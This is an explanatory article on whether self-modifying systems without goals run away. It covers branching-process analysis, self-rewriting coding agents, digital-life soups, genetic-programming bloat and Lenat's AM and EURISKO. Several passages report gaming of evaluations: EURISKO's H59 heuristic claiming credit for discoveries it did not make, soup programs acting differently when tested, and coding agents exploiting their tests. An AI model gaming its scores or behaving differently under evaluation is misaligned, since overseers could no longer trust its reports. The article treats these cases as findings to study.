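# Unchecked self-modification: does a system that rewrites itself without a goal accelerate without limit?

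## What would it mean for a self-modifying system to run away?

A self-modifying system is a program, or a group of programs, that can change itself. It may change its code, its tools, its goals, its prompts (the written instructions that steer a language model), or its weights (the numbers a model learns in training). In 1950, Alan Turing was already discussing machines that alter their own rules. By 2026, several research groups had built coding agents (language models with tools for writing software) that edit their own source code.

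Much of the interest in self-modifying systems goes back to the idea of an "intelligence explosion", which *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965 he suggested that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could then design even better ones. For this to happen, something has to sort better designs from worse. Without that sorting, the outcome is much less clear. The system still produces changes, each prompted by the one before, and still adopts some of them. It might speed up without limit, but it might also drift, get stuck repeating the same changes or stop working.

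"Runaway free association" is a fair description of the first possibility, but it is not an established technical term. Free association here means producing each idea because the last one prompted it, whether or not it serves a purpose. "Runaway" is harder to define because it can refer to a system's activity, size or capability.

### Propose, gate, adopt

Self-modification runs in a loop. The system proposes a candidate, which is a change it has not yet adopted. A gate, which may be a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person, decides whether the candidate goes in. If it does, the changed system starts the next round. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*, write one round as

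Aₜ₊₁ = R(Aₜ, F(P(Aₜ)))

where Aₜ is the system at round t: its language model together with the software, tools and prompts around the model (the scaffold). P builds a candidate out of the current system. F examines the candidate and returns it with some feedback, and R uses the feedback to settle which version goes on to the next round. The gate, in the sense used here, is F and R together.

Because P includes Aₜ, whatever the system adopted last time can help write the next candidate, though it doesn't always. An agent that stores a useful fact about tax law has modified itself, but the fact will probably not help it write better modifications. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement by whether a retained change alters how the system produces the next one.

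Turing described much the same loop, with a person deciding which changes to keep. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he proposed building a simple "child machine", teaching it, seeing how well it learned and then trying another. He compared changes to the machine to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will fix it.

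### What can be missing from the loop

A search can be "unchecked" in several ways, and a system may lack one kind of constraint while keeping the others.

A self-modifying system may lack an objective, meaning a standard of what counts as better, or it may lack a gate, meaning a check that accepts or rejects each change. People easily confuse the two because the usual gate is a test score that stands in for the objective. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) separates them. Its true objective is a score that may be impossible to compute, since whether an agent is better can depend on behaviour that no finite test covers. Its gate is a program that must stop and return a decision.

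An experiment from November 2026 separates the two in practice. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*, Ren, Rong and colleagues (2026) built a coding agent called ELITE that rewrites its scaffold without seeing how well a candidate performs on programming tasks. In each round it writes seven modifications of itself, compares the code and merges the parts that fit together. In one case, it combined a modification that let it read a command's complete output with one that reported the command's exit status. The only gates are mechanical checks that the new version compiles, loads, changes only permitted files and gets through a short trial of its main functions. With these gates and no task score, the agent's average success rate on three programming benchmarks rose from 62.7% to 76.1%. When the researchers removed the gates as well, it ended at 52.0%, below its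 starting rate.

So a system can improve without a task score, at least over ten rounds, but removing some very undemanding gates made it worse. Even the ungated version still had a purpose of sorts, because its language model was instructed to find and fix limitations in the current code, and it drew on what it had learned in training about good software.

Even a sound standard does little good if the system can rewrite it. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a loop in which the improving program cannot edit its own acceptance criteria. A small model in that loop went from 20% to 70% accuracy on questions held back for testing. The Red Queen Gödel Machine instead evolves its agents and their evaluators together, according to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), so the standard changes along with the system.

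Turing asked how a machine's rules of operation can change if they are supposed to describe everything the machine will ever do. He answered that the rules that change are of a "less pretentious kind", while a deeper layer stays fixed, and he suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. The parallel is slightly awkward because Americans can amend their Constitution too, although doing so is harder than passing a law.

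Lastly, a system may face no penalty for using resources, so nothing discourages it from trying another candidate or adding another thousand lines of code. From here on, an unchecked search is one in which no objective or gate outside the system's control limits what it adopts. Such a search may still face a penalty for the computing it uses, and on any real machine it will.

### Turing's atomic pile

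The picture of ideas setting off more ideas until something breaks also comes from Turing's 1950 paper. He was answering an objection he credited to Ada Lovelace, that a machine can only do what we tell it to do. On that view, he wrote, a person injects an idea into the machine, which responds and then falls quiet, like a piano string struck by a hammer. He also compared the machine to an atomic pile, an early form of nuclear reactor. A neutron that enters a pile below the critical size causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a large enough pile the disturbance grows until it destroys the pile.

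Turing thought that most human minds are subcritical, meaning that an idea put to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply. He thought a "smallish proportion" are supercritical, and that a single idea may lead them to a whole theory made up of secondary, tertiary and more remote ideas. He left open whether a machine could be supercritical, and called the analogy one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" rather than claiming that it settled the question.

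The comparison can be expressed mathematically as a branching process. Francis Galton and Henry Watson studied these processes in the 1870s to find out how surnames die out, and the physicist Leo Szilard applied the same mathematics to neutrons in the late 1930s. Suppose each idea independently sets off a random number of further ideas, with an average of m, called the branching number. One idea then leads, on average, to m ideas in the first generation, m² in the second, and mⁿ in the nth.

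With m = 0.8, the generations average 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on, so a chain averages 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 ideas in total, counting the first. Individual chains vary widely. If the number of offspring per idea follows a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent chance events), the standard deviation of the total is 10, twice the average. A burst of twenty or thirty ideas is therefore poor evidence that a system is supercritical.

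With m = 1.2, the twentieth generation averages 1.2²⁰, or about 38 ideas, and the average keeps rising forever. Yet most chains die out before then. A chain dies out only if every branch started by its first idea dies out, so for Poisson offspring the probability of extinction, q, satisfies q = e^(1.2(q − 1)), which gives q ≈ 0.69. Some 30% of chains end at once because the first idea leads to nothing, and most of the others that fail do so within a few generations. The average of 38 includes a large majority of dead chains and a minority that are still alive, with about 120 ideas each in that generation.

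There is only about a 2% chance that ten independent starting ideas will all die out by chance, so a supercritical system with a steady supply of prompts will almost certainly run away eventually.

The assumption that m stays constant is doubtful. It can fall as a chain of ideas returns to old ones and produces fewer new ones. A self-modifying system might also raise its own m. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) explores this possibility using a "recursive reproduction number" for AI research. In its model, self-amplifying improvement begins when the feedback crosses a critical boundary, whatever the system's level of intelligence. The model describes growth in the capacity to do research, which requires much more than a supply of ideas.

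Association can also continue forever without multiplying. *Free concepts association* (Russo and Treves, 2011) models it in a network that stores memories as attractors, which are states the network settles into. Each memory loses stability while it is active, and the network jumps to another. The jumps either stop after a finite sequence or continue indefinitely, depending on how many memories the network holds, how densely its units connect and how much noise there is. Even when the jumps continue indefinitely, each memory leads to only one other, so the branching number, in Turing's terms, is about 1 and the process never speeds up.

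### Why surplus ideas only lengthen the queue

A branching process measures time in generations, which have no fixed length in hours. This matters a lot on a computer, because someone has to pay for the processing.

Suppose a machine can process 100 candidates an hour and each one produces an average of 1.2 more. Once it has enough work to stay busy, it clears 100 candidates an hour and gains 120, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After 1,000 hours, 20,000 candidates are waiting and a new one has to wait 200 hours, but the machine still processes 100 an hour. Each generation is a fifth larger than the last but also takes a fifth longer to process, so generation size grows exponentially with each generation but only linearly over time.

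The supercritical machine has run away in the sense that its backlog grows without limit, but it has not accelerated. It would accelerate only if it got more hardware, which is an input from outside, or found candidates that make the machine itself faster or better at choosing what to work on. Whether it finds any depends on what the candidates contain, which the branching number does not measure.

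Ren and colleagues compared ELITE, which spends no time testing candidates on tasks, with the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that does run such tests. From the same starting point, ELITE made about 16 attempts at self-modification an hour, while the Darwin Gödel Machine made 0.58. Although ELITE made attempts about 28 times as often, it scored roughly the same on the benchmark that the older system had used for its tests (85.6% against 86.7%). ELITE scored 10.0 and 6.6 percentage points higher on two other benchmarks, which are useful gains but far from proportional to the increase in attempts.

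### Activity, size and capability

A system runs away in activity when the number of ideas or candidates it produces grows without bound. The AI company Anthropic saw a mild case in its early research agents, which would start 50 subagents (helper copies with their own tasks) for a simple query, search endlessly for nonexistent sources, and distract one another with updates. The extra work made the agents worse at the job, and the engineers fixed the problem mainly by rewriting the prompts.

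Runaway in size is unbounded growth in the length or complexity of the system. The familiar example is bloat in genetic programming, which breeds programs by recombining parts of earlier ones. *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, a 2017 research note, reports runs of up to 100,000 generations on a logic problem with six inputs and therefore only 64 possible cases. Some of the programs grew to more than a hundred million nodes, but even these runs suggested a limit to bloat.

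Evidence from genetic programming suggests that selecting for an objective drives bloat. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* (2024) cites a 1994 finding by Tackett that average growth in size is proportional to selection pressure, and that bloat does not occur when the search ignores fitness completely. One explanation is that random changes landing in useless code do no damage, so programs padded with it pass on their behaviour intact.

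Runaway in capability is unbounded growth in what a system can do. The standard example is Good's hypothetical intelligence explosion. Most people who worry about self-modifying machines have this kind of runaway in mind, and neither a long queue nor a very long program is evidence of it.

A quantity can grow without limit at a constant growth rate. If it grows exponentially, it doubles in a fixed time, such as every year, and eventually passes any level, but it is finite on every date. In a finite-time blow-up, the doublings get quicker. If the first takes a year and each doubling takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into two years, and the equation has no value after that. Self-sustaining acceleration lies between these two cases. The growth rate keeps rising while outside inputs such as labour and computing power stay fixed, whether or not the curve ever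 reaches infinity.

The best-known blow-up forecast was about human population. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, assumed that humans who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population grows at a faster rate. The curve they fitted to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ had a typical error of about 7% and went to infinity in late 2026, give or take five and a half years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives the forecast's doubling times as about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025.

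The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the curve fit world population well for three decades and began to fail around 1993. World population is now a little over 8 billion. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. That criticism is slightly unfair, because the 1960 paper did call for a "peoplo-stat", a mechanism to bring the birth rate down, though its equation had no term for one.

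## What happens when programs rewrite one another and nothing scores the result?

Even without its gates, the coding agent ELITE had instructions to look for flaws in its code. Researchers in artificial life, a field that builds lifelike processes in software, have run systems without such instructions. They let programs overwrite one another and don't intervene. A change lasts if the code carrying it gets copied, and disappears if other code overwrites it.

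### Tierra

The best-known early system of this kind is Tierra, a simulated computer built by the biologist Thomas Ray. As *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes, he started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that only copied itself. The computer's memory, called the "soup", had room for 60,000 instructions. A routine called the slicer gave every program a turn on the processor. When the soup was about 80% full, another routine, the reaper, began deleting programs, generally the oldest first, though it deleted programs that made errors sooner. The simulator also occasionally flipped a bit, so some copies came out different.

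Ray had to design a machine language for this because ordinary machine code is "brittle", meaning almost any random change breaks the program. The discovery program EURISKO had similar trouble when it mutated its own rules. Tierra's language has only 32 instructions, and a program finds a piece of code by searching nearby memory for a matching pattern, which may be inside another program.

One flipped bit can turn the pattern that marks a program's copying routine into the pattern that marks the program's end. A program with this mutation measures itself as 45 instructions long, so it copies only those and leaves out the copying routine. The offspring can't reproduce alone, but it can run a neighbour's copying routine, and it has less to copy. Ray called these offspring parasites. When they became too common, too few hosts were within reach, so the parasites died back and the hosts recovered.

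Other programs then evolved immunity to the parasites. Some captured a parasite's processor, so that it copied them instead, and drove the parasites extinct. Programs that could reproduce only in groups later replaced them, and 27-instruction cheaters then exploited these group-dependent programs. Ray had designed none of these strategies, but all of them serve only to get a program copied.

### A soup of random bytes

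Ray supplied the first replicator himself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024), in *Computational Life*, wanted to know whether replicators would appear without one. They filled a soup with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes, and repeated the following steps:

1. Pick two programs at random and join them end to end.
2. Run the resulting 128 bytes as code, stopping after 8,192 characters if the program hasn't ended by then. Code and data share the same string, so the program can overwrite any part of itself as it runs.
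3. Cut the string in the middle and put both halves back in the soup, whatever state they are in.

The language, BFF, extends Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values are instructions. They move two pointers along the string, increase or decrease a byte by one, copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's, and make loops. Most other values do nothing. In each epoch, random pairs from all over the soup go through the three steps, and in the standard runs 0.024% of the bytes also mutate.

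Self-replicators took over in 40% of 1,000 runs within about 16,000 epochs. One was a palindrome, so when it copied itself backwards into the neighbouring half of the string, the copy was identical to the original.

The researchers detected takeovers by compressing the soup. They calculated how many bits per byte the soup would need if each byte were independent of the others, then subtracted the number a good compressor used. Random bytes need 8 bits each and don't compress, so the difference is close to zero. A soup full of copies of one 64-byte program might need up to 6 bits per byte on the first measure, if all 64 bytes differ. It needs almost none after compression, because the compressor can store the program once and refer back to it. A sudden rise in the difference therefore shows that something is copying itself.

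These replicators were probably not there at the start. When the researchers stopped runs after 128 epochs, enough time for an existing replicator to spread, they saw a takeover in only 3 of 1,000. Takeovers were about as common without mutation, and when the researchers also fixed the pairings in advance, about half of the runs had one.

When the researchers added a working, hand-written replicator to a random soup, it took over only 22% of the time. In about half of its encounters a replicator is the right-hand program, and the code on the left may destroy it before it can run. Most of the supercritical chains of ideas in Turing's analogy also die out early. A replicator that gets established typically fills half the soup in a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the soup's size. If its numbers doubled every time, one program would become 131,072 after 17 doublings.

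Replicators also arose in soups that used Forth, an older programming language, and the machine code of the Z80, a real 8-bit processor. In one version of Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and replicators took over nearly every run within 1,000 epochs. They never arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest replicator the researchers could write in it took 60 bytes. They then designed a variant in which 25 bytes were enough, but that soup also stayed random after billions of executions. When they planted a replicator in either version, it often took over, so the obstacle was producing the first one.

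SUBLEQ can in principle run any computation. So can a system that Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) built in *Self-replication and Computational Universality*. The system is a row of cells updated by a fixed local rule, in which small computing heads halt if they meet or enter one another's territory. The paper proves that the system can't sustain non-trivial self-replication, because nothing can pass from one head to another. The ability to run any computation is therefore not enough even to get copying started.

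### Finding a replicator and spreading it

*BFF* (Knierim, Versari and colleagues, 2026) mostly refuted the idea, suggested by the 2024 experiment, that programs rewriting one another are good at discovering replicators. Two of the researchers from the 2024 experiment also worked on the 2026 paper.

Compression can detect a replicator only after it has spread, so the team built a direct test. It runs a program beside random noise, takes whatever ends up in the noise's place, runs that beside fresh noise, and continues for five generations. The test repeats this in nine separate lines, and a program passes if at least 48 of its 64 bytes survive consistently. The team could then count how many programs each method went through before the first replicator appeared.

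| Source of programs | Programs tested before the first replicator, on average |
|---|---|
| Uniformly random bytes | 29 million |
| BFF soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup does about six times as well as blind guessing, but only one-eleventh as well as a coin flip between instructions and filler. The extra value in the last row helps because 64 is the distance from the start of one program to the start of the next.

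Drawing whole programs from scratch changes far more bytes than an interaction does, so the team also tried mutating existing programs at about the soup's rate of change. With the best-tuned bytes, this took between 520,000 and 1.9 million programs, still fewer than the soup needed. With uniformly random bytes, it took between 200 million and 950 million, far more than the soup needed.

So the result depends heavily on tuning by people who knew which bytes were instructions and how long the programs were. Nobody built this information into the soup, but the soup seems to acquire some of it, since the bytes it writes late in a run make much better raw material than random ones. Interaction still performed poorly here as a search method, because such a simple adjustment does better.

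Interaction does matter for how replicators spread. The team blocked interactions that assembled longer stretches of code from pieces copied earlier. Replicators still appeared, only a little more slowly except under the harshest limits, but they no longer took over. Mutation alone can't produce a takeover, because it changes each program separately and gives a successful program no way to overwrite its neighbours.

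### A small reward for arithmetic

The programs in the soups described so far copy themselves but do nothing else useful. Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, added a weak objective. They divided 524,288 random Z80 programs of 32 bytes each among 32 separate grids, or niches. Programs in each niche had their own polynomial to calculate, such as 2n or n² + n, without a multiplication instruction, which the Z80 lacks.

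Before a program interacted with another, the simulator tested it on three inputs. If it got all three right, it interacted with a probability of up to 1, minus a small penalty for computing time. If it failed, the probability was 0.3. The simulator never copied programs, so one that could do the arithmetic but not copy itself got no lasting benefit from passing. The partner was usually a neighbour, but 5% of the time it could come from any niche.

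Over a million epochs, replication and arithmetic emerged together, though not smoothly. The first replicators to spread were long chains of instruction pairs, with each pair copying two bytes, and they used all 32 bytes of the program. As they spread, the number of solved tasks fell, because they overwrote programs that could do the arithmetic and had no room for it themselves. Later replicators used LDIR, a Z80 instruction that copies a block of memory. They needed only a few bytes for copying, and the number of solved tasks rose again once they took over.

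When the team ran the soup without the tests and their reward, LDIR replicators still won, since they survive mutation better, but they took longer. Every program selected for an interaction in these runs went ahead with it, so the populations had more chances to copy themselves, yet they still changed more slowly.

The team then disabled LDIR and its closest relatives. That left LDD, which copies one byte at a time and needs a loop around it. LDD replicators consistently but slowly took over when the tests were running, while without the tests the takeover was still incomplete after ten million epochs. A modest preference for programs that could do arithmetic therefore led to better copying machinery, which copying alone had failed to produce in that time.

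But the reward wasn't enough by itself. Niches that never exchanged programs solved nothing harder than linear formulas. Giving a single task the entire population, 32 times as many programs as a niche, didn't help much, and neither did partial credit for nearly right answers. Niches solved harder tasks only when they received a few programs at a time from niches that had solved easier ones. Somebody had to write that range of tasks, so the objective contained more outside help than the change from 0.3 to 1 suggests.

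Programs also solved arithmetic tasks less often when they had to evolve their own copying code. In a control experiment, the simulator did the copying, leaving all 32 bytes free for arithmetic. Programs then solved the quadratic tasks in more than 96% of runs on average, against roughly 50–60% when they had to copy themselves. They solved cubic tasks in 21–31% of runs when the simulator did the copying and 4–7% when they copied themselves.

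As a side effect of the penalty for computing time, programs in a minority of runs evolved to behave differently during tests. During a test, a register (a small storage slot in the processor) held the input, which was usually not zero. During an interaction, it always held zero. The programs checked this register and stopped early only when it held a test input, which saved steps.

### Growth without function

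The random-byte soups provide little evidence about runaway growth in program size, because their programs have a fixed length. Tierra's programs can grow, and Ray could favour small or large ones by changing how much processor time larger programs received. Parasites flourished when he favoured small programs. When he favoured large ones, programs usually grew steadily and levelled off in the upper hundreds of instructions, but in one run they passed 23,000 with no sign of levelling off.

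With no preference for small or large programs, they stayed near their original size for between 178 million and 1.44 billion executed instructions. Within another million or two executed instructions, they jumped to lengths of 400 to 800 instructions, where they usually stayed. Two communities died out soon after their dominant programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions. Ray suspected that the genomes had "melted".

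Tierra generally made one copying error per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions, so 3% to 8% of an 80-instruction program's copies contained an error. Only 37% to 67% of a 1,000-instruction program's copies would be free of errors, even before counting other mutations. Unless copying becomes more accurate, a long program eventually stops producing working offspring.

Programs in genetic programming have grown much larger than this, but an objective scores them. In one run in *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations*, programs kept growing until one hit a limit of a million nodes (a node is one operation or input), while the part that affected the output averaged only 497 nodes. In runs with selection switched off, the average size wandered up and down instead. If the programs all became tiny, they stayed that way, because swapping parts between tiny programs can't build a large one.

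In *Fitness Causes Bloat*, Langdon and Poli (1997) explained why an objective would have this effect. They evolved programs to guide an artificial ant along a trail, with and without selection, and found that the tendency to grow came from selection. Once a search has a fairly good program, improvements are rare, and most of the offspring that survive do only as well as their parents. There are many more long ways than short ways to write a program with a given behaviour. The formula *x*, for example, can also be written as *x* + 0 or *x* + 0 + 0. The number of possible shapes for a program tree also rises steeply, from 42 with five two-input operations to 16,796 with ten. A search that accepts any equally good version will therefore mostly find longer ones.

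A more mechanical explanation can also be true alongside this one. In the long runs, offspring damaged by swapping parts tended to be small and to come from smaller-than-average programs. Selection removed them, which raised the average size a little each time. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* adds that padding that protects a program from damage also makes the program harder to improve.

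Genetic programming provides the clearest case of runaway growth in program size, but this growth isn't acceleration in the sense that matters for self-improvement. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (2019) reports runs of up to a million generations, in which some programs reached 400 million nodes. After the first few generations, size typically grew more slowly than the square of the number of generations, so each doubling took longer than the last. Even if size had grown as the full square, a program that took 100 generations to reach some size would have needed another 41 to double it, and one that took 10,000 would have needed another 4,100. Fitness on that problem continued to improve over thousands of generations.

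Useless code tends to disappear when programs must use limited computing power to run it. In the simulations of *The Struggle for Existence* (2023), leaner programs displaced bloated ones under this constraint. Longer programs won only when each program could have at most one mutation, regardless of its length, because useless code then made a harmful mutation less likely. When every instruction in a program could mutate, rather than just one, length gave no advantage.

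Padding can also help a replicator when the system has no objective. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues ran Forth on one long tape, starting at random positions, and the replicators that emerged tended to have a long useless section in front of a short working one. Starting halfway through a working section usually causes an error, so the padding provides a safe place to start. More padding also means fewer copies, which limits its length.

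### What copying selects for

If nobody specifies a goal, the programs that leave the most surviving copies become common. Withstanding mutation and overwriting helps a program do this, as does being short when time or space is scarce. The most extreme example is Walter Fontana's 1990 experiment, in which functions took other functions as input and produced new ones. The entire population often converged on the identity function, which returns whatever it receives. When applied to itself, it produces another identity function, so it replicates perfectly even though it does nothing to its input.

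An ability other than copying is an advantage only if it leads to more copies. In Cicala and colleagues' soup, arithmetic spread because it earned extra interactions, but the early replicators still wiped much of it out. Capability increased there, but only up to what 32 bytes could hold. None of the experiments here showed runaway growth in capability. In Gregory Chaitin's mathematical model, evolving programs do improve without limit, but the model scores every program.

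The soups did show a limited burst of activity. When two programs meet in BFF, there is room for at most two copies afterwards, so a replicator's branching number can't exceed 2. Better replicators get closer to that limit, so even in an endless soup their numbers would grow exponentially at a rate that levels off. In a real soup, space runs out, copies begin to overwrite other copies, and the branching number falls to about 1.

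These are small experiments, and Agüera y Arcas and colleagues leave open how much complexity such systems could produce. Life on Earth is a reason for caution, since copying and selection produced very capable organisms without anyone setting a goal. But that took billions of years, in a world where finding food and escaping predators led to more offspring. In most of these soups, programs have only other programs to find or escape.

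## What happens when a program judges its own discoveries?

In most of the soups, a program's success depended only on getting copied. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, built two programs in the 1970s and early 1980s that also had no particular end goal, but they rated their own results for interest and used the ratings to choose what to work on next. The first, AM, could not change the rules behind its ratings, while its successor, EURISKO, was able to change them.

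### AM and its agenda

Before AM, Lenat had written a program that reproduced one specific piece of software perfectly and could do nothing else. He blamed this on giving the program a target. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) quotes him as wanting "a program that doesn't know where it's going". He chose mathematics because a researcher there can play with concepts without aiming at anything.

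AM (Automated Mathematician) started with 115 concepts from set theory, such as union and equality. As Lenat described in *AM* (1976), each concept was a record with about 25 slots for its definition, examples and so on. One slot held its Worth, a score from 0 to 1,000. Most of the other slots were empty at first. About 250 heuristics (rules of thumb) covered how to fill them, when to define a new concept and what made a result interesting.

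AM kept an agenda, a ranked list of tasks such as "fill in examples of primes", and always worked on the top one. A heuristic that proposed a task had to attach reasons, which determined the task's rank and how much computing time it got.

*AM article for AI Handbook* (Lenat, 1979) includes part of a run in which AM had just defined the divisors of a number. Using a heuristic for examining extreme cases, AM looked for numbers with very few divisors. It found none with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two, and 11 with three. The numbers with three divisors were all perfect squares, and their square roots all had exactly two divisors. AM raised the ratings of the concepts involved, and the person watching renamed "Numbers-with-2-divisors" as "Primes".

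AM went on to conjecture that every number has a unique prime factorization, and that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (Goldbach's conjecture). It had no way to prove either.

### Taking the ratings away

Lenat then tested how much the ratings mattered, in experiments he described in *Results* (1976), a chapter of his thesis. When he set the Worth of every starting concept to 200, AM made much the same discoveries in the same order, but each took about three times as long. Overrated concepts proved dull, AM eventually explored the underrated ones, and many of the scores returned to roughly their old values.

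In a harsher experiment, he had AM choose tasks at random from the whole agenda and never discard any, with the starting concepts again given equal Worth. The number of concepts grew rapidly, but most were useless. The agenda typically held about 500 tasks, and AM ran at least a hundred times slower. This was the closest AM came to an unchecked search, and its capability collapsed while its activity grew out of control.

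Lenat thought that unlimited processors, working on every task at once, would produce big discoveries ever faster, because the agenda would grow exponentially. But someone would have to supply exponentially more processors. Simulating them all on one processor, which Lenat called "a losing idea", would only lengthen the queue.

### Why the good ideas ran out

AM's discoveries also got worse while its ratings were switched on. In AM's best run, Lenat counted roughly 25 winning concepts, 100 acceptable ones and 60 losers, so about two-thirds were at least acceptable. According to Johnson, the share of good concepts fell from 62.5% to under 10% after the first 200 discoveries. AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. These percentages reflect Lenat's judgment of what was good. AM's own measure of interest evidently did not keep the bad concepts out.

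Lenat's first explanation was that AM was now working on number theory with heuristics he had written for sets. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1980) claimed more generally that with a fixed set of heuristics, the rate of useful discoveries gradually falls. He added some heuristics for number theory, but they raised the share of good concepts only slightly. The obvious next step was a program that discovered its own heuristics, using the methods that had worked on mathematics.

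When Lenat let the heuristics modify one another, the results were "terrible" for years. The failure led him to a different explanation of why AM had worked. AM's concepts were short programs in LISP, a language with close ties to mathematics, and AM made new concepts largely by editing that code.

Lenat (1983), in *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, shows how one small edit can turn a test for equality into the beginnings of counting. To test whether two sets are equal, a program can take an element from the first set, check that it is also in the second, remove it from both, and repeat until both are empty. If an edit deletes the check, the program removes any element from each set instead. It then tests whether the sets run out at the same time, and so whether they have the same number of elements.

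The heuristics were much longer programs, often with more than a page of code in a single slot, and the same kind of edit almost always ruined them. AM's mathematical definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page as it ran, so its edits to them succeeded less often.

### Heuristics that change heuristics

In EURISKO, Lenat broke each heuristic into smaller pieces and stored it as a record with dozens of slots, like any other concept. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and edits began to produce useful heuristics again.

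Lenat describes one such edit in *EURISKO*. A heuristic called H12 had often been successful, and EURISKO had another heuristic for generalizing anything with a good record, so it replaced an AND with an OR in H12's conditions. The new version was flagged as potentially relevant much more often, but was actually relevant no more often than before. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several new heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, a rule against replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent. This is recursive self-improvement on a very small scale, since the new rule affects how EURISKO writes later heuristics.

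Worth scores went up and down with experience. For example, when EURISKO designed warships for a game, the energy gun's Worth fell from 500 to 100 because simulated battles showed that enough armor made ships immune to it. Heuristics also had Worth scores, and EURISKO gave priority to running those with higher scores, other things being equal.

Improving heuristics was slow. Testing one took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because EURISKO might have to create and test a dozen concepts to do so. In about 500 hours on mathematics, it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. None was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. Lenat also thought changing heuristics was "potentially explosive" and therefore had to be rare. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin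 Hanson later argued over what EURISKO's record implies about an intelligence explosion.

### The Traveller tournament

EURISKO's best-known success came in July 1981, at a national tournament in San Mateo, California, for the science-fiction war game Traveller. Players had a trillion imaginary credits to spend on a fleet. Each ship had about 50 design features, and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so nobody could check every design.

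EURISKO designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and turned the differences between winners and losers into new heuristics. Johnson puts the total at some 10,000 battles. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armored, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, EURISKO lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and its opponent lost only 5, but after four exchanges EURISKO had 46 left and its opponent had 1. It won the tournament, and won again in 1982 under new rules.

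Lenat gave himself the larger share of the credit for the 1981 win, which he split "about 60/40%". Each morning he had gone through the night's results, removed heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded the ones he liked. He said neither he nor EURISKO could have won alone.

EURISKO's tournament result is good evidence of its capability but poor evidence for open-ended search, because EURISKO had a clear objective, winning battles, and Lenat also filtered its results. It mostly found loopholes in the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, still enough to run the ship.

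### When the rules worked on themselves

Some of EURISKO's mutated heuristics did little except trigger themselves again, which put the program in an infinite loop. This is perhaps the purest case of runaway free association in either program, but each firing set off only one more, so the loop never sped up. EURISKO guarded against loops in general by limiting the time and memory for each task. It also recorded what each function normally used, so it could detect that it was probably stuck even when the loop was subtle.

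A heuristic called H59, one of the first that EURISKO wrote, was more worrying. Its Worth quickly rose to 999, almost the maximum. Lenat was excited but couldn't see what was so good about it. After watching it closely, he found that whenever a new conjecture received a high Worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. EURISKO gave heuristics credit for the valuable things they had created, so H59 was getting credit for other heuristics' discoveries.

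The cap of 1,000 kept the score from growing without limit, but it did not prevent false credit. Lenat found this kind of cheating hard to prevent because the heuristics could access all of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify. EURISKO was then no longer fully unchecked, since it could not change part of the gate. Modern coding agents have found similar ways to exploit the tests that score them.

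Lenat had also stored EURISKO's control code, which chose topics, tasks and heuristics, in a form the program could edit, originally so that it could improve that code. But the edits "always resulted in bugs", which he attributed to the program's limited knowledge of programming and of how learning works. He reported no fix. The bugs themselves probably slowed self-modification, because a program with a broken main loop cannot write its next improvement.

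EURISKO did a little better on other parts of its code. LISP has a fast test for whether two things are the same object (EQ) and a slower one for whether they have the same contents (EQUAL). EURISKO found that EQ was a special case of EQUAL and tried swapping one for the other throughout its code. Most swaps were useless or harmful, but a few were improvements. It also discovered how to overwrite some of LISP's basic objects and damage the environment it ran in, and Lenat had trouble keeping it from happening again.

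During an experiment, EURISKO produced a heuristic for deleting all machine-made heuristics on the grounds that they were terrible. That heuristic was also machine-made and was among the first to be deleted, so the failure needed no repair. Lenat acknowledged that this was luck. If the deletions had happened in a different order, EURISKO could have lost much of what it had learned.

### What made AM work?

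Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, complained that AM performed impressively but its techniques were obscure, which made it hard for others to build on. Lenat's own reporting did not always help. He wrote that AM received no help from the user in its best run, but his listing of that run shows that the user supplied three algorithms, for square roots, factorizations and divisors.

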